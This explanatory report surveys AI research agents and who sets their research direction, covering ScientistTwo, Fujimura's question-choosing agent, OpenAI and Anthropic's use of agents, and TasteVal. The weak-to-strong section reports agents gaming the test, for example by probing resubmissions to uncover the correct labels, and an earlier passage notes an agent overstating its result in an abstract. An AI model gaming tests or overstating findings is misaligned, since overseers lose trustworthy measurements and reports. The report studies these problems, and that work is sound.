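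It also matters which reviewer a system has worked with. On the spotlight problems, one round of revision raised the acceptance rate substantially with both reviewers. A second round raised it from 80% to 94% with ScholarPeer but lowered it from 73% to 69% with the Stanford reviewer. The first revision seems to have improved the papers, while the second seems mainly to have tailored them to ScholarPeer.

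In the shadow evaluations, the Stanford reviewer was the most lenient of the AI reviewing tools and recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected. But it rejected all 46 papers from seven earlier systems that Nam and colleagues used for comparison, including three from the second version of The AI Scientist.

Human reviewers provide the best evidence in ScientistTwo's favour. Nine of them compared its 33 papers on NeurIPS problems with accepted papers by people, on a scale where 3 means equal and higher numbers favour the system. The average was 3.0 overall, 3.5 for the choice of benchmarks and rival methods, and 2.9 for the soundness of the method. This suggests that the successful papers are competitive. But the comparison again left out the five problems on which the system failed, and the reviewers, unlike Africa and Nguyen, had not spent months on each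 question.

### Why the results differ

Neither the model nor the budget explains why ScientistTwo did so much better than the agents in the shadow evaluations. Its coding agent ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. A project took 2.5 days on average and cost $3,765 in model use and computing, compared with six days and $3,000 in model use alone for the agents in the shadow evaluations.

ScientistTwo started from a published paper, which had already settled which data to use, what to measure and which rival methods to beat, and had shown that at least one approach works. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to work all of this out themselves, and the experts' worst criticisms were about these choices. ScientistTwo did choose which weakness to address and how, so it set a smaller question within the one it received.

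ScientistTwo's program also made some of the decisions that the other agents handled badly. It tests several ideas, keeps adding untried ones and ends a project when nothing works, while an OpenClaw agent had to decide for itself to start again. This suggests better scaffolds could fix part of the problem. Kirgis and colleagues asked their twelve collaborators beforehand whether a stronger scaffold could make up for a failure. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

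The criteria for success also differed. ScientistTwo succeeded if it beat the published method, even by a small margin, whereas Epoch AI required a gain comparable to SDPO's. Sol's modest improvement might well have counted as a success by ScientistTwo's criterion. Much like ScientistTwo, Epoch AI's agents had a working method and a metric to improve, and their best result was a small gain built on existing techniques.

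The results are therefore consistent if current agents are good at improving an existing method and much worse at larger inventions and open questions. Nam and colleagues call ScientistTwo an "autonomous scientific pioneer", but they also say future work should go beyond "local algorithmic refinements". In one case the system made three successive improvements to an algorithm that splits text into pieces for a language model, each time starting from its own previous method. The gains were 10.9%, 9.6% and 8.2%. Throughout, it worked on the problem people had given it at the start.

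A more direct comparison would be to give ScientistTwo the two questions from the shadow evaluations, without a published solution to start from, and have the same experts grade its papers. If it did well, the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found would be largely due to scaffolding. If it failed, its earlier success would have depended on people first turning an open question into a well-defined problem.

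## What do the systems study when they are left to choose the question?

ScientistTwo and the agents in the shadow evaluations all worked on problems that people had given them. In an October 2026 experiment, Fujimura, of Otsuma Women's University in Japan, gave an agent only a broad research area and let it choose the question. The agent finished a paper in all five runs that counted. Its questions were sensible but modest, and it repeatedly used the same few data sources.

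### An ordinary coding agent

Fujimura used the coding agent Codex with the model GPT-6.1 Sol, and built no special research software around it. Three other agents had supporting parts:

- **A management agent** (Claude Opus 5.5) started each run, restarted it after usage limits and passed on the review, using fixed messages.
- **A critic** (GPT-6 Astra) commented once on the research agent's five best candidate questions.
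- **A reviewer** (also Claude Opus 5.5) reran the study from its records and reviewed the draft paper.

The research agent had 12 hours to write a paper and two more to respond to the review. Fujimura opened the terminal, entered the access key and gave no research advice.

People still had a lot of influence before each run began. The agent worked from an instruction document of about 7,300 words, plus another 2,400 words on how to form a question.

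### Forming a question

The procedure has six steps:

1. The agent writes down the first three questions that come to mind. These can score at most 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. It lists at least six computing technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, and restates each as a general ability. It then looks for people outside computer science who couldn't judge something without that ability, and writes at least twelve questions. In one run, software that separates the sounds in a recording led to a question about faint bird calls.
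3. It puts every question through six checks. It revises or discards a question if the study would work without the new technology, for example, or if the answer follows from definitions. It discards a question if no possible answer would change anyone's decision.
4. It searches for earlier work on the top five questions, runs small trials of the top three, and scores all the candidates on seven qualities.
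5. It sends the top five to the critic without their scores, and decides which criticisms to accept. It may not use the critic's own ranking or topics.
6. It picks the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. It then writes down the claim it hopes to make and the three likeliest objections.

The agent applies these rules to itself, and nothing enforces them. In one run, it wrote in its notes that the mathematical question could have been studied before 2024, but it kept the question anyway.

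### How the instructions changed the questions

Fujimura developed the system over 13 earlier runs, revising the instructions along the way. The candidate questions changed a good deal depending on the few words that set the research area. The table shows six of these runs.

| Run | Area in the instructions | Model | Main subject of the candidates | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | Claude Opus 5.5 | AI or tools for it (9 of 16) | Errors in coding agents' editing tools |
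| **6** | Computer science, for future AI research agents to read | Claude Opus 5.5 | AI behaviour or research practice (16 of 19) | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| **9** | Computer science, for people in the field to read | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer systems (11 of 15) | Document retrieval |
| **10** | Same as run 9 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer systems (9 of 15) | Savings from caching |
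| **11** | No field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | GPT-6.1 Sol | Societal problems (14 of 15) | Monitoring of PFAS chemicals in drinking water |
| **13** | Same hint, starting from new technologies | Claude Opus 5.5 | Societal problems (15 of 15) | Translation of Japan's weather warnings |

The largest shift came in run 11, when Fujimura removed computer science and added one sentence suggesting societal problems that open data could help discover or solve. Chance probably doesn't explain the shift. Runs 9 and 10 had almost the same area setting and produced seven matching pairs of candidates, although neither run had access to the other's output. None of run 11's candidates matched any of theirs.

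But these runs weren't a controlled comparison, so they can't show that the sentence alone caused the shift. In the same revision, Fujimura also named a new audience and told the agent not to take topics from the limits on its own run. That last instruction could also have contributed, because seven of the 15 candidates in run 10 had concerned compression, storage, caching or deduplication, which resemble those limits. In other revisions, Fujimura also changed the model. Most versions of the instructions had only one run, and Fujimura classified the candidates. A controlled test would repeat the same instructions many times with and without the sentence.

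The model also seems to affect the choice of question within an area. In run 13, Claude Opus 5.5 based 14 of its 15 candidates on Japanese institutions and data. GPT-6.1 Sol used no Japanese institutions or data in its runs on societal problems, even when its instructions were in Japanese.

### The five counted runs

For the evaluation, Fujimura translated the instructions into English and stopped changing them. The research area was now a new technology applied to a societal problem.

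| Run | Question | Answer in the final paper |
|---|---|---|
| **14** | Can yearly satellite data detect changes in US tree cover? | Corrections to the method brought no consistent improvement |
| **15** | How much do published forecasts reveal about several places being hot at once? | They leave a wide range of possibilities, which one extra statistic narrows |
| **16** | Which sites should surveyors check to track crop diversity in Switzerland? | Revisiting the same sites beat picking new ones, but assuming no change was better still |
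| **17** | How should mapmakers choose training points to find small wetlands? | Satellite summaries beat seasonal images in the main test, but not reliably elsewhere |
| **18** | Do satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water patterns? | Not established |

The agent wrote 77 candidate questions in these runs, all about society or the environment and none about AI. The largest groups concerned the environment (17), disasters and water (14), and food and agriculture (12). The agent spent 33 to 72 minutes choosing the question, roughly a tenth of the working time before the first draft.

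The choices were much less varied than the nine fields they covered. AlphaEarth, a dataset that summarises a year of satellite measurements for each small patch of land, appeared on the list of technologies in all five runs and in four of the chosen studies. GenCast, a weather model, was also on all five lists. The first "obvious" candidate was always about heat.

Fujimura attributes this partly to the procedure, since few new technologies have both public outputs and public data to check them against. The model probably contributed too, because models tend to produce a narrow range of ideas, but all five runs used the same model, so its effect can't be isolated. The agent could also have read earlier runs, since Fujimura told it not to but did not block access.

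### From 17 candidates to one claim

In run 18, the agent wrote 17 candidate questions, starting from seven technologies. A question about bird calls scored second highest, but the agent dropped it because it couldn't get access to the sound-separation model. It chose to test whether satellite summaries help identify wetlands with similar water regimes (how often and how long they are wet).

In response to the critic's six points about this question, the agent changed its main comparison to measure what the satellite summaries add to public data on terrain, surface water and drainage. This made the test harder, because a lot about where water collects can already be inferred from those data. The agent also limited its claim to agreement with the categories in a national wetlands inventory, since it had no measurements from the wetlands themselves.

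The first draft reported an improvement. The reviewer reproduced all the numbers but found a serious fault in the interpretation. In a planned control, the agent had shuffled the satellite summaries among the wetlands so that they no longer matched. The shuffled summaries changed the results about as much as the real ones, so the improvement might have had nothing to do with the satellite data. Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule to qualify its claim in this case, but it did not apply the rule in the abstract.

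After the review, the agent rewrote its main result to say that an improvement due to the satellite data "was not established". This is a good outcome for the review process, but the agent had spent almost 12 hours on a question whose answer turned out to be unremarkable.

In each of the other runs, the critic also changed how the agent measured or compared things, but not which question it chose.

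### Scores from AI reviewers

Two more models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed every final paper twice. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they could search the web but not see the code or data.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness (out of 5)** | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| **Novelty (out of 5)** | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| **Generality (out of 5)** | 2.6 | 2.0 |
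| **Research question (out of 5)** | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| **Overall (out of 10)** | 5.4 | 4.1 |

Gemini rated all five papers good enough for a workshop, while Muse Wonder answered "yes" in three of its ten reviews and "borderline" in the other seven. Neither gave a clear "yes" for the main track of a leading conference. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the models rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. The agent was therefore weaker at finding questions whose answers could be surprising than at carrying out the research.

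No human expert has rated the papers, although Fujimura plans such an evaluation. The registered plan called for five runs, not counting the pilot. After seeing the results of three runs, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and cancelled the last run. This change probably makes little difference, because the pilot used the same instructions and models, and the agent also completed the other four runs.

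### What human experts think of machine-chosen questions

The lack of human reviewers is a more serious gap, because people and language models can disagree sharply about research questions. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared questions from language models with those that human researchers had pursued in recent computer science papers. Each model received the earlier papers that had most influenced the human work and proposed five questions. In 50 cases, two experts and two AI judges compared the best of GPT-5.5's questions with the human one and chose the less obvious. The experts did not know which question came from the model.

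| Judge | Preferred the human question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1** | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| **Expert 2** | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts found many of the machine questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues also asked Gemini, the AI judge, to rate how much the questions depended on one source, from 0 to 3, with higher scores meaning more dependence. It gave the human questions 0.47 and the models' questions between 1.00 and 1.55. Gemini seems to have been able to identify narrow questions but didn't treat narrowness as a lack of novelty.

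This suggests that human experts might rate Fujimura's questions lower than the AI reviewers did. The comparison was demanding, though, because the human questions came from published, highly cited papers. The two experts also agreed with each other in only 60% of cases.

People and models may also disagree about which questions matter to a whole field. In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models propose "grand questions" for 2026 and narrowed them down over several rounds of voting. In the last round for AI, ten professors and 30 AI agents playing professors each cast ten votes among 30 questions. One question, about how to build common standards for evaluating AI, received seven votes from the professors and none from the agents.

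Zhao and colleagues measured the overall disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two groups spread their votes identically. It was 0.352 for the future questions and 0.209 for a similar vote on the breakthroughs of 2025. But all 30 agents ran on GPT-5, so their votes were closer to one opinion than to 30 independent ones. Two groups of professors might also disagree more about the future than about the past, which the study did not test.

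### Ruling out repeated ideas

An AI system can sometimes notice that its ideas are repetitive and correct this itself. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory at the Institute of Science Tokyo where agents study defects in diamond that respond to microwave pulses. Several agents proposed questions based on a description of the equipment, and another agent, acting as principal investigator, decided which to pursue.

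Over about 30 hours, this agent rejected 75 proposals because they were already known, illogical, unimportant or impossible to test. A few recurring ideas accounted for 52 of the first 56 proposals that the agents wrote from scratch. A manager agent then banned these ideas, and the next nine proposals explored seven new directions.

The principal investigator finally accepted a question that came from revising a rejected proposal. The question was how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the response to any sequence of up to *L* pulses. The agents proved that the answer is *L*² + 1, or 10 for three pulses, whereas the revised proposal had shown only that 91 would be enough.

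They then tested the predictions in the laboratory. The first results matched them, but the agents called the experiment inconclusive because the signal had drifted and had jumped when someone switched on the lights. A more careful experiment supported the predictions.

This is stronger evidence than Fujimura's that a system can find a worthwhile question, because the answer was exact and the experiment could have contradicted it. But Mansouri and colleagues report one successful project, which isn't enough to estimate a success rate. People also limited the system's choice by supplying the equipment and asking for a theoretical question in information science that the equipment could test.

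### Consulting a researcher's taste

Another approach is to give the system a record of what a particular researcher finds worth studying. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (August 2026), using a simulated four-legged robot that has to cross a room full of obstacles. People specified the robot's sensors, its walking controller and the test, and the agents looked for better ways to steer it. An earlier version of the system had drifted into small refinements of whichever method was currently best.

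The new version requires a written prediction before every experiment, and the agents cannot change it afterwards. It also includes kkanbu, a 54-entry record of one researcher's taste, drawn mostly from interviews. One entry reads: "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me". When the agents face a decision, such as which experiment to run next, a language model finds the relevant entries and answers in the researcher's voice.

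Zhang and colleagues ran the system with and without kkanbu on eleven lines of research. The score is a weighted success rate out of 100.

| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiments** | 45 | 34 |
| **Hypotheses refuted, among completed experiments** | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| **Best score from training** | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| **Experiments that adjust a finished controller** | 5 | 0 |

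Neither version drifted, so the written predictions and the other fixed rules may have been enough to prevent it. Kkanbu changed what the agents explored but did not improve the scores from training. Only the version with kkanbu tried adjusting a controller after training. Adding a filter that limits movement towards obstacles raised one controller's score from 87.5 to 92.4, the highest in the study. Part of this gain may be luck, because the researchers chose the best of five settings using the test itself.

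Kkanbu also helped carry lessons between lines of research. Without it, about seven lines separately turned up the same fact, that the expert controller they were learning from never stepped sideways, before one of them acted on it.

It is less surprising that kkanbu widened the search given that the researcher's record it contained explicitly lists adjustment after training as one of four places to look. The record directed the system's search, much as Fujimura's added sentence did. The comparison is also uncertain because a different researcher ran each version and the instructions both versions shared already reflected much of the same taste.

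### A derivation for every question

*FirstResearch* (Wang, 2026) tries to make questions easier to check before anyone spends time on them. For each candidate question, a language model fills in a certificate with definitions, assumptions, a proposed mechanism, a hypothesis and the smallest test that could decide it. The model also states what observation would refute the hypothesis and which assumption would then have to change. A program sends back weak certificates for one round of repair.

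In one example, Wang supplied the topic of when an agent should learn a new skill instead of combining old ones. The system narrowed this to the question of how much the old skills must overlap before combining them works worse than learning a new one. That question is much easier to test than the original topic, and a scientist can see which result would prove the hypothesis wrong.

On ten topics about AI agents, an AI judge gave FirstResearch an average of 4.76 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for the best of three simpler systems. A second AI judge ranked the systems in the same order. But three of the five scoring criteria were derivation, falsifiability and clarity of mechanism, which the certificate requires. When Wang removed the certificate, the score fell to 0.92, which may reflect the missing fields more than the quality of the questions.

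The repair rules could also make the questions more alike, because they favour thresholds and points where a method fails. Nobody carried out the proposed experiments, and no human expert rated the questions. The certificate makes a question easier to inspect, but there is no evidence yet that it leads to more important ones.

### Choosing the area

People set the field in all of this work except Fujimura's first development run, in which GPT-6 Sol received no field and no procedure for choosing a question. It listed two candidates, both in mathematics, and chose a version of the birthday problem, which concerns the probability that two people in a group share a birthday. It finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours.

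A single early run provides very little evidence of what current systems would study with complete freedom. Run 11 doesn't settle this either, because Fujimura removed the field and suggested societal problems at the same time. Fujimura proposes trying the system without any hint.

Even that test would cover only the first choice of an area. Each of Fujimura's runs ended after one paper, so the agent never had to decide from its results whether to keep studying wetlands or move to another area. There is reasonable evidence so far that agents can choose a workable question within an area and answer it without help, but almost none on whether they can choose the area well.

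## Who sets the direction when AI companies use agents for their own research?

Research inside an AI company doesn't end after one paper, so somebody has to keep deciding which areas to work on and which projects to drop. OpenAI and Anthropic now give agents much of the work of developing new models, but both report that people still set the direction. Tests by Anthropic and by outside researchers suggest that agents are becoming good at choosing experiments to reach a fixed goal, but there is much less evidence on whether they can choose the goal.

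### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set targets of building a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the first target. It defines the intern as a system that completes "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

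An intern of this kind doesn't have to set any direction. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI researcher asked GPT-5.6 Sol to post-train a smaller model called Luna. The researcher told Sol to find suitable training settings, choose the graphics processors, start the training and check that it was running properly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* includes a clarification from Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own training and Sol had to adapt them to Luna. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks. People had already decided to build Luna and worked out most of how to train it.

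Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The definition also has no threshold for success, such as a success rate on tasks of a given length, so outsiders can't check the result. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than the human staff worked. The staff now use agents heavily, but running time does not measure output. One agent running around the clock adds three workdays a day, whether it solves a problem or keeps repeating a mistake. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the figure as three days of "research output", although it measures only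 running time. The company also counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the company's computing power had grown too, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of the total.

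Planning's small share of the output fits OpenAI's statement that people set the direction, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. Planning could be a small share even if agents made every major decision, because a decision to abandon a line of research takes one sentence, while the program that tests the next idea may take thousands of lines. The share is also weak evidence of how well agents can plan, because researchers may not ask them for plans.

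OpenAI also looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over six months, more than half of those that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. People therefore often steer agents even on work that a person could finish in a day, which is shorter than some of the tasks in the definition of the intern. But the figure doesn't distinguish a small clarification from a change of direction, and a researcher may step in when the agent would have succeeded anyway. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

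The most direct evidence is OpenAI's statement that "people still set our research priorities". OpenAI adds that people judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company is describing itself here, and it has reasons both to advertise its agents and to reassure the public about them.

### The 2028 target

OpenAI defines its next target, an automated AI researcher, less exactly. OpenAI says it would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If Kahn is right, going from intern to researcher is a much larger step than going from tasks of a few days to tasks of a few months, because the system would choose research questions that people now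 choose.

It is unclear how much of the agenda OpenAI wants to hand over to AI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in an interview reported by The Decoder in March 2026 that AI was not yet at a level where he would let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". In September, according to Kahn, he wrote that the main challenge is to automate AI research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process".

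### An outside assessment at Anthropic

OpenAI's figures come from the company alone, but Anthropic let METR examine its research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

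This acceleration did not require agents to set the direction. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, it comes mainly from AI helping human researchers. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". These conclusions are hard for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

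### Nine agents and a weak teacher

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much agents can do once people have set a goal. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. Researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

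In the main test, a model sees two replies to a user and predicts which one people preferred. The weak teacher, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen series, labels the training examples and gets some of them wrong. A larger Qwen model, the student, learns from these labels.

The floor is the teacher's own accuracy. The ceiling is the accuracy that the student reaches when it trains on the correct labels. The score is the share of the gap between them that a training method recovers:

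share recovered = (student's accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five days, or 800 hours of combined agent time, at a cost of about $18,000. Given the floor and ceiling above, the student model would reach 64.6% accuracy with the researchers' best method and 79.4% with the agents' method.

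The agents devised their own methods and designed every experiment. One method finds training examples that the strong model represents similarly. If similar examples have the same label from the teacher, the label is more likely to be right. The method ranks the examples using this and other signals, then trains the student on the top half. It recovered 75% of the gap. The agents also succeeded with several approaches the researchers had expected to fail.

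The percentages make the comparison with the two researchers look more impressive than it is. The researchers adapted published methods, while the agents started with the researchers' code and were free to invent new methods. The agents also worked more hours in total than two people could in a week. And they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test.

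### What people decided and what failed to transfer

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people chose the problem, the models, the data and the score. It acknowledges that the team deliberately chose a problem that is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success.

People also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as examining the model's internal workings or changing how much each training example counts. These directions were vague, but without them the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Even then, they recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had.

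In preliminary trials, agents did worse when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, because the agents moved on to full experiments before running small tests of whether an idea was sound. But ScientistTwo did well with a fixed program, so the best amount of structure may depend on the task.

The agents' best method also worked on two other kinds of data, recovering 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking computer code. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened the results on code.

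The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic describes this in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test, so the best method may remain untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method poorly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

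The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the mathematics test, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Others changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and they disqualified the entries they caught.

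Wen and colleagues conclude that designing tests that agents can't game is replacing proposing ideas as the main difficulty in this kind of research. Designing the tests is also a way of setting the direction, because the agents will pursue whatever scores well on them.

### Better next steps than people's detours

Most research has no score that updates after every experiment, so researchers have to judge what to try next. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported a study of such judgements in the company's own work. The study used 129 moments from sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track.

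Several Claude models read the session up to the detour and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time.

Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice was poor, so even an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of being better. The percentages therefore don't mean that the models have better judgement than the researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

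How a model would do overall depends on how often researchers go astray. If they do so in a share *q* of moments, and the two results apply to the same model, its proposal would win in this share of cases:

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

This exceeds one half only when *q* is above about 68%. The model would win most of the time only if researchers chose poorly at more than two-thirds of all such moments, which seems unlikely for experienced staff.

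The second set also shows that the judge, itself a model, didn't always favour Claude's proposals, though it could still have had a milder preference for them. Nobody carried out those proposals, so the judge had information about where the researcher's choice had led but could only predict where the model's would have led. Machine-generated ideas have looked better as proposals than as finished projects. The increase between models is more informative than either percentage, because both models faced the same moments. It suggests that newer models are better at avoiding mistakes that a researcher made.

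### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a test of research taste, avoids some of these problems by carrying out the experiments. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but measures only the last two. Its eight tasks are unpublished. In a similar task described in the paper, a researcher selects a tenth of a large collection of web text in nine languages to train a small model. The lower the trained model's error in predicting new text, the better the score.

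In each attempt, either a model or a human expert acts as the researcher. The researcher describes an experiment but never writes code, and a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 carries out the experiment and reports the results. Because every researcher uses the same coding agent, differences between attempts come mainly from the choice of experiments. Each attempt can use 40 hours on one graphics processor.

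Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. The main measure is how much computing time the expert and the model each need to reach the same score:

efficiency = expert's computing time / model's computing time

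If the expert needs all 40 hours and a model reaches the expert's final score in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, equivalent to reaching their final score in about 17 hours. Because there were only eight tasks, the true figure could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

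This is strong evidence that a model can choose experiments well when it has a clear goal. It is better evidence than the next-step study because the experts were trying to do their best and the experiments produced real results. The experts still had some advantages. The strongest attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

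The models' success also didn't depend on inventing anything. Another model classified 540 of the models' submitted solutions and identified none with a component new to the literature. The better attempts mostly combined existing techniques, sometimes with changes. But the experts didn't invent anything either, so the tasks may not have required it.

### Why choosing experiments differs from choosing goals

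An agent can be excellent at choosing its next experiment but poor at choosing its goal, because a fixed goal gives it a way to check each experiment. For example, an agent that predicts when algae will bloom in a lake can compare each forecast with the recorded date, drop the methods that do badly and try others. After a hundred experiments, it may forecast blooms very well, but none of the results would show whether it should have studied the lake's fish instead. That depends on who needs the forecasts, what other scientists are working on and what a study of the fish might have found.

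The same difference affects how models learn. Developers can train a model on thousands of experiments that each return a score within hours, but it may take years to find out whether a decision to enter a new research area was right. Developers also have far fewer of these decisions to train on.

Jaffe and Sherburn took a small step in this direction by hiding the score on four of the tasks. People had still chosen the tasks, but the models had to work out how to measure progress, and usually built their own tests. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

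Another benchmark, TASTE, comes closer to testing the choice of goals. Anthropic researchers asked AI safety specialists to compare research proposals, and kept 92 pairs on which the specialists' preferences were relatively reliable. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance with so few pairs. TASTE measures agreement with experts rather than how well the proposed research turns out, but it gives no sign that the skill models show in TasteVal extends to choosing among projects.

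### Could direction-setting be one more skill that improves?

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire. Models were once bad at explaining jokes, solving linguistic riddles and reasoning about what other people believe, and they improved at all three. Anthropic sees the next-step study as an early sign that research judgement is improving too.

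Anthropic also argues that AI research could speed up greatly even if models never acquire good taste. Ideas that change the field, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents can do much of this work while people concentrate on the direction.

The possible gain follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic cites. If people spend a share *d* of a project's work on setting the direction, and AI makes everything else *k* times as fast, then:

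overall speed-up = 1 / (*d* + (1 − *d*) / *k*)

If direction-setting takes 5% of a project's time and agents make the rest ten times as fast, the project becomes about seven times as fast. Direction-setting then takes up about a third of the remaining time. However fast the agents become, the project can't become more than 20 times as fast unless people also make their decisions faster or delegate some of them to agents. Companies would therefore have a growing incentive to delegate direction-setting, whether or not models are good at it. Anthropic already reports that its staff have many more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

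Anthropic itself raises a possibility that counts against the prediction about taste. More data and computing power may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and a new kind of model may be needed. Anthropic thinks a general stall in AI progress is unlikely, because every ability it can measure has kept improving. But its next-step study measured choices within an investigation, and the company offers no comparable trend for choosing what to investigate. Jokes and riddles are also a weak comparison, because a person can tell almost at once whether a model has explained a joke correctly.

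TasteVal gives some support to both sides. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so they are quickly getting better at one part of research taste. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the progress mostly to tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods, and warn that it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

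Agents might also succeed without good taste by trying very many ideas. Anthropic suggests this may explain the weak-to-strong results, and Wen and colleagues question whether research needs taste or only diversity. But this worked on a problem where each training run took less than two hours and a server returned a score. A company can't try thousands of directions for its largest models, because each full-scale attempt uses far more computing power. It has to choose a few before it knows the results, and good judgement is most valuable in making that choice.

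## Does original research need an agent that pursues long-range goals?

A research project can take months, and the important result may come only after many failures. Some AI safety researchers think that only an agent that pursues long-range goals could complete such a project, and that such an agent would be dangerous. Others think that tool AI, which offers information or proposals and lets people decide what to do, could do as much for science. The dispute is older than today's language models, but the systems of 2024 to 2026 provide some evidence on it.

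The case for danger has three premises:

1. Original research takes long chains of steps, past obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that manages this steers persistently towards an outcome.
3. Persistent steering by a highly capable system is dangerous.

If all three are true, any AI system that can do original research by itself is dangerous.

### Google Maps as a model for AI

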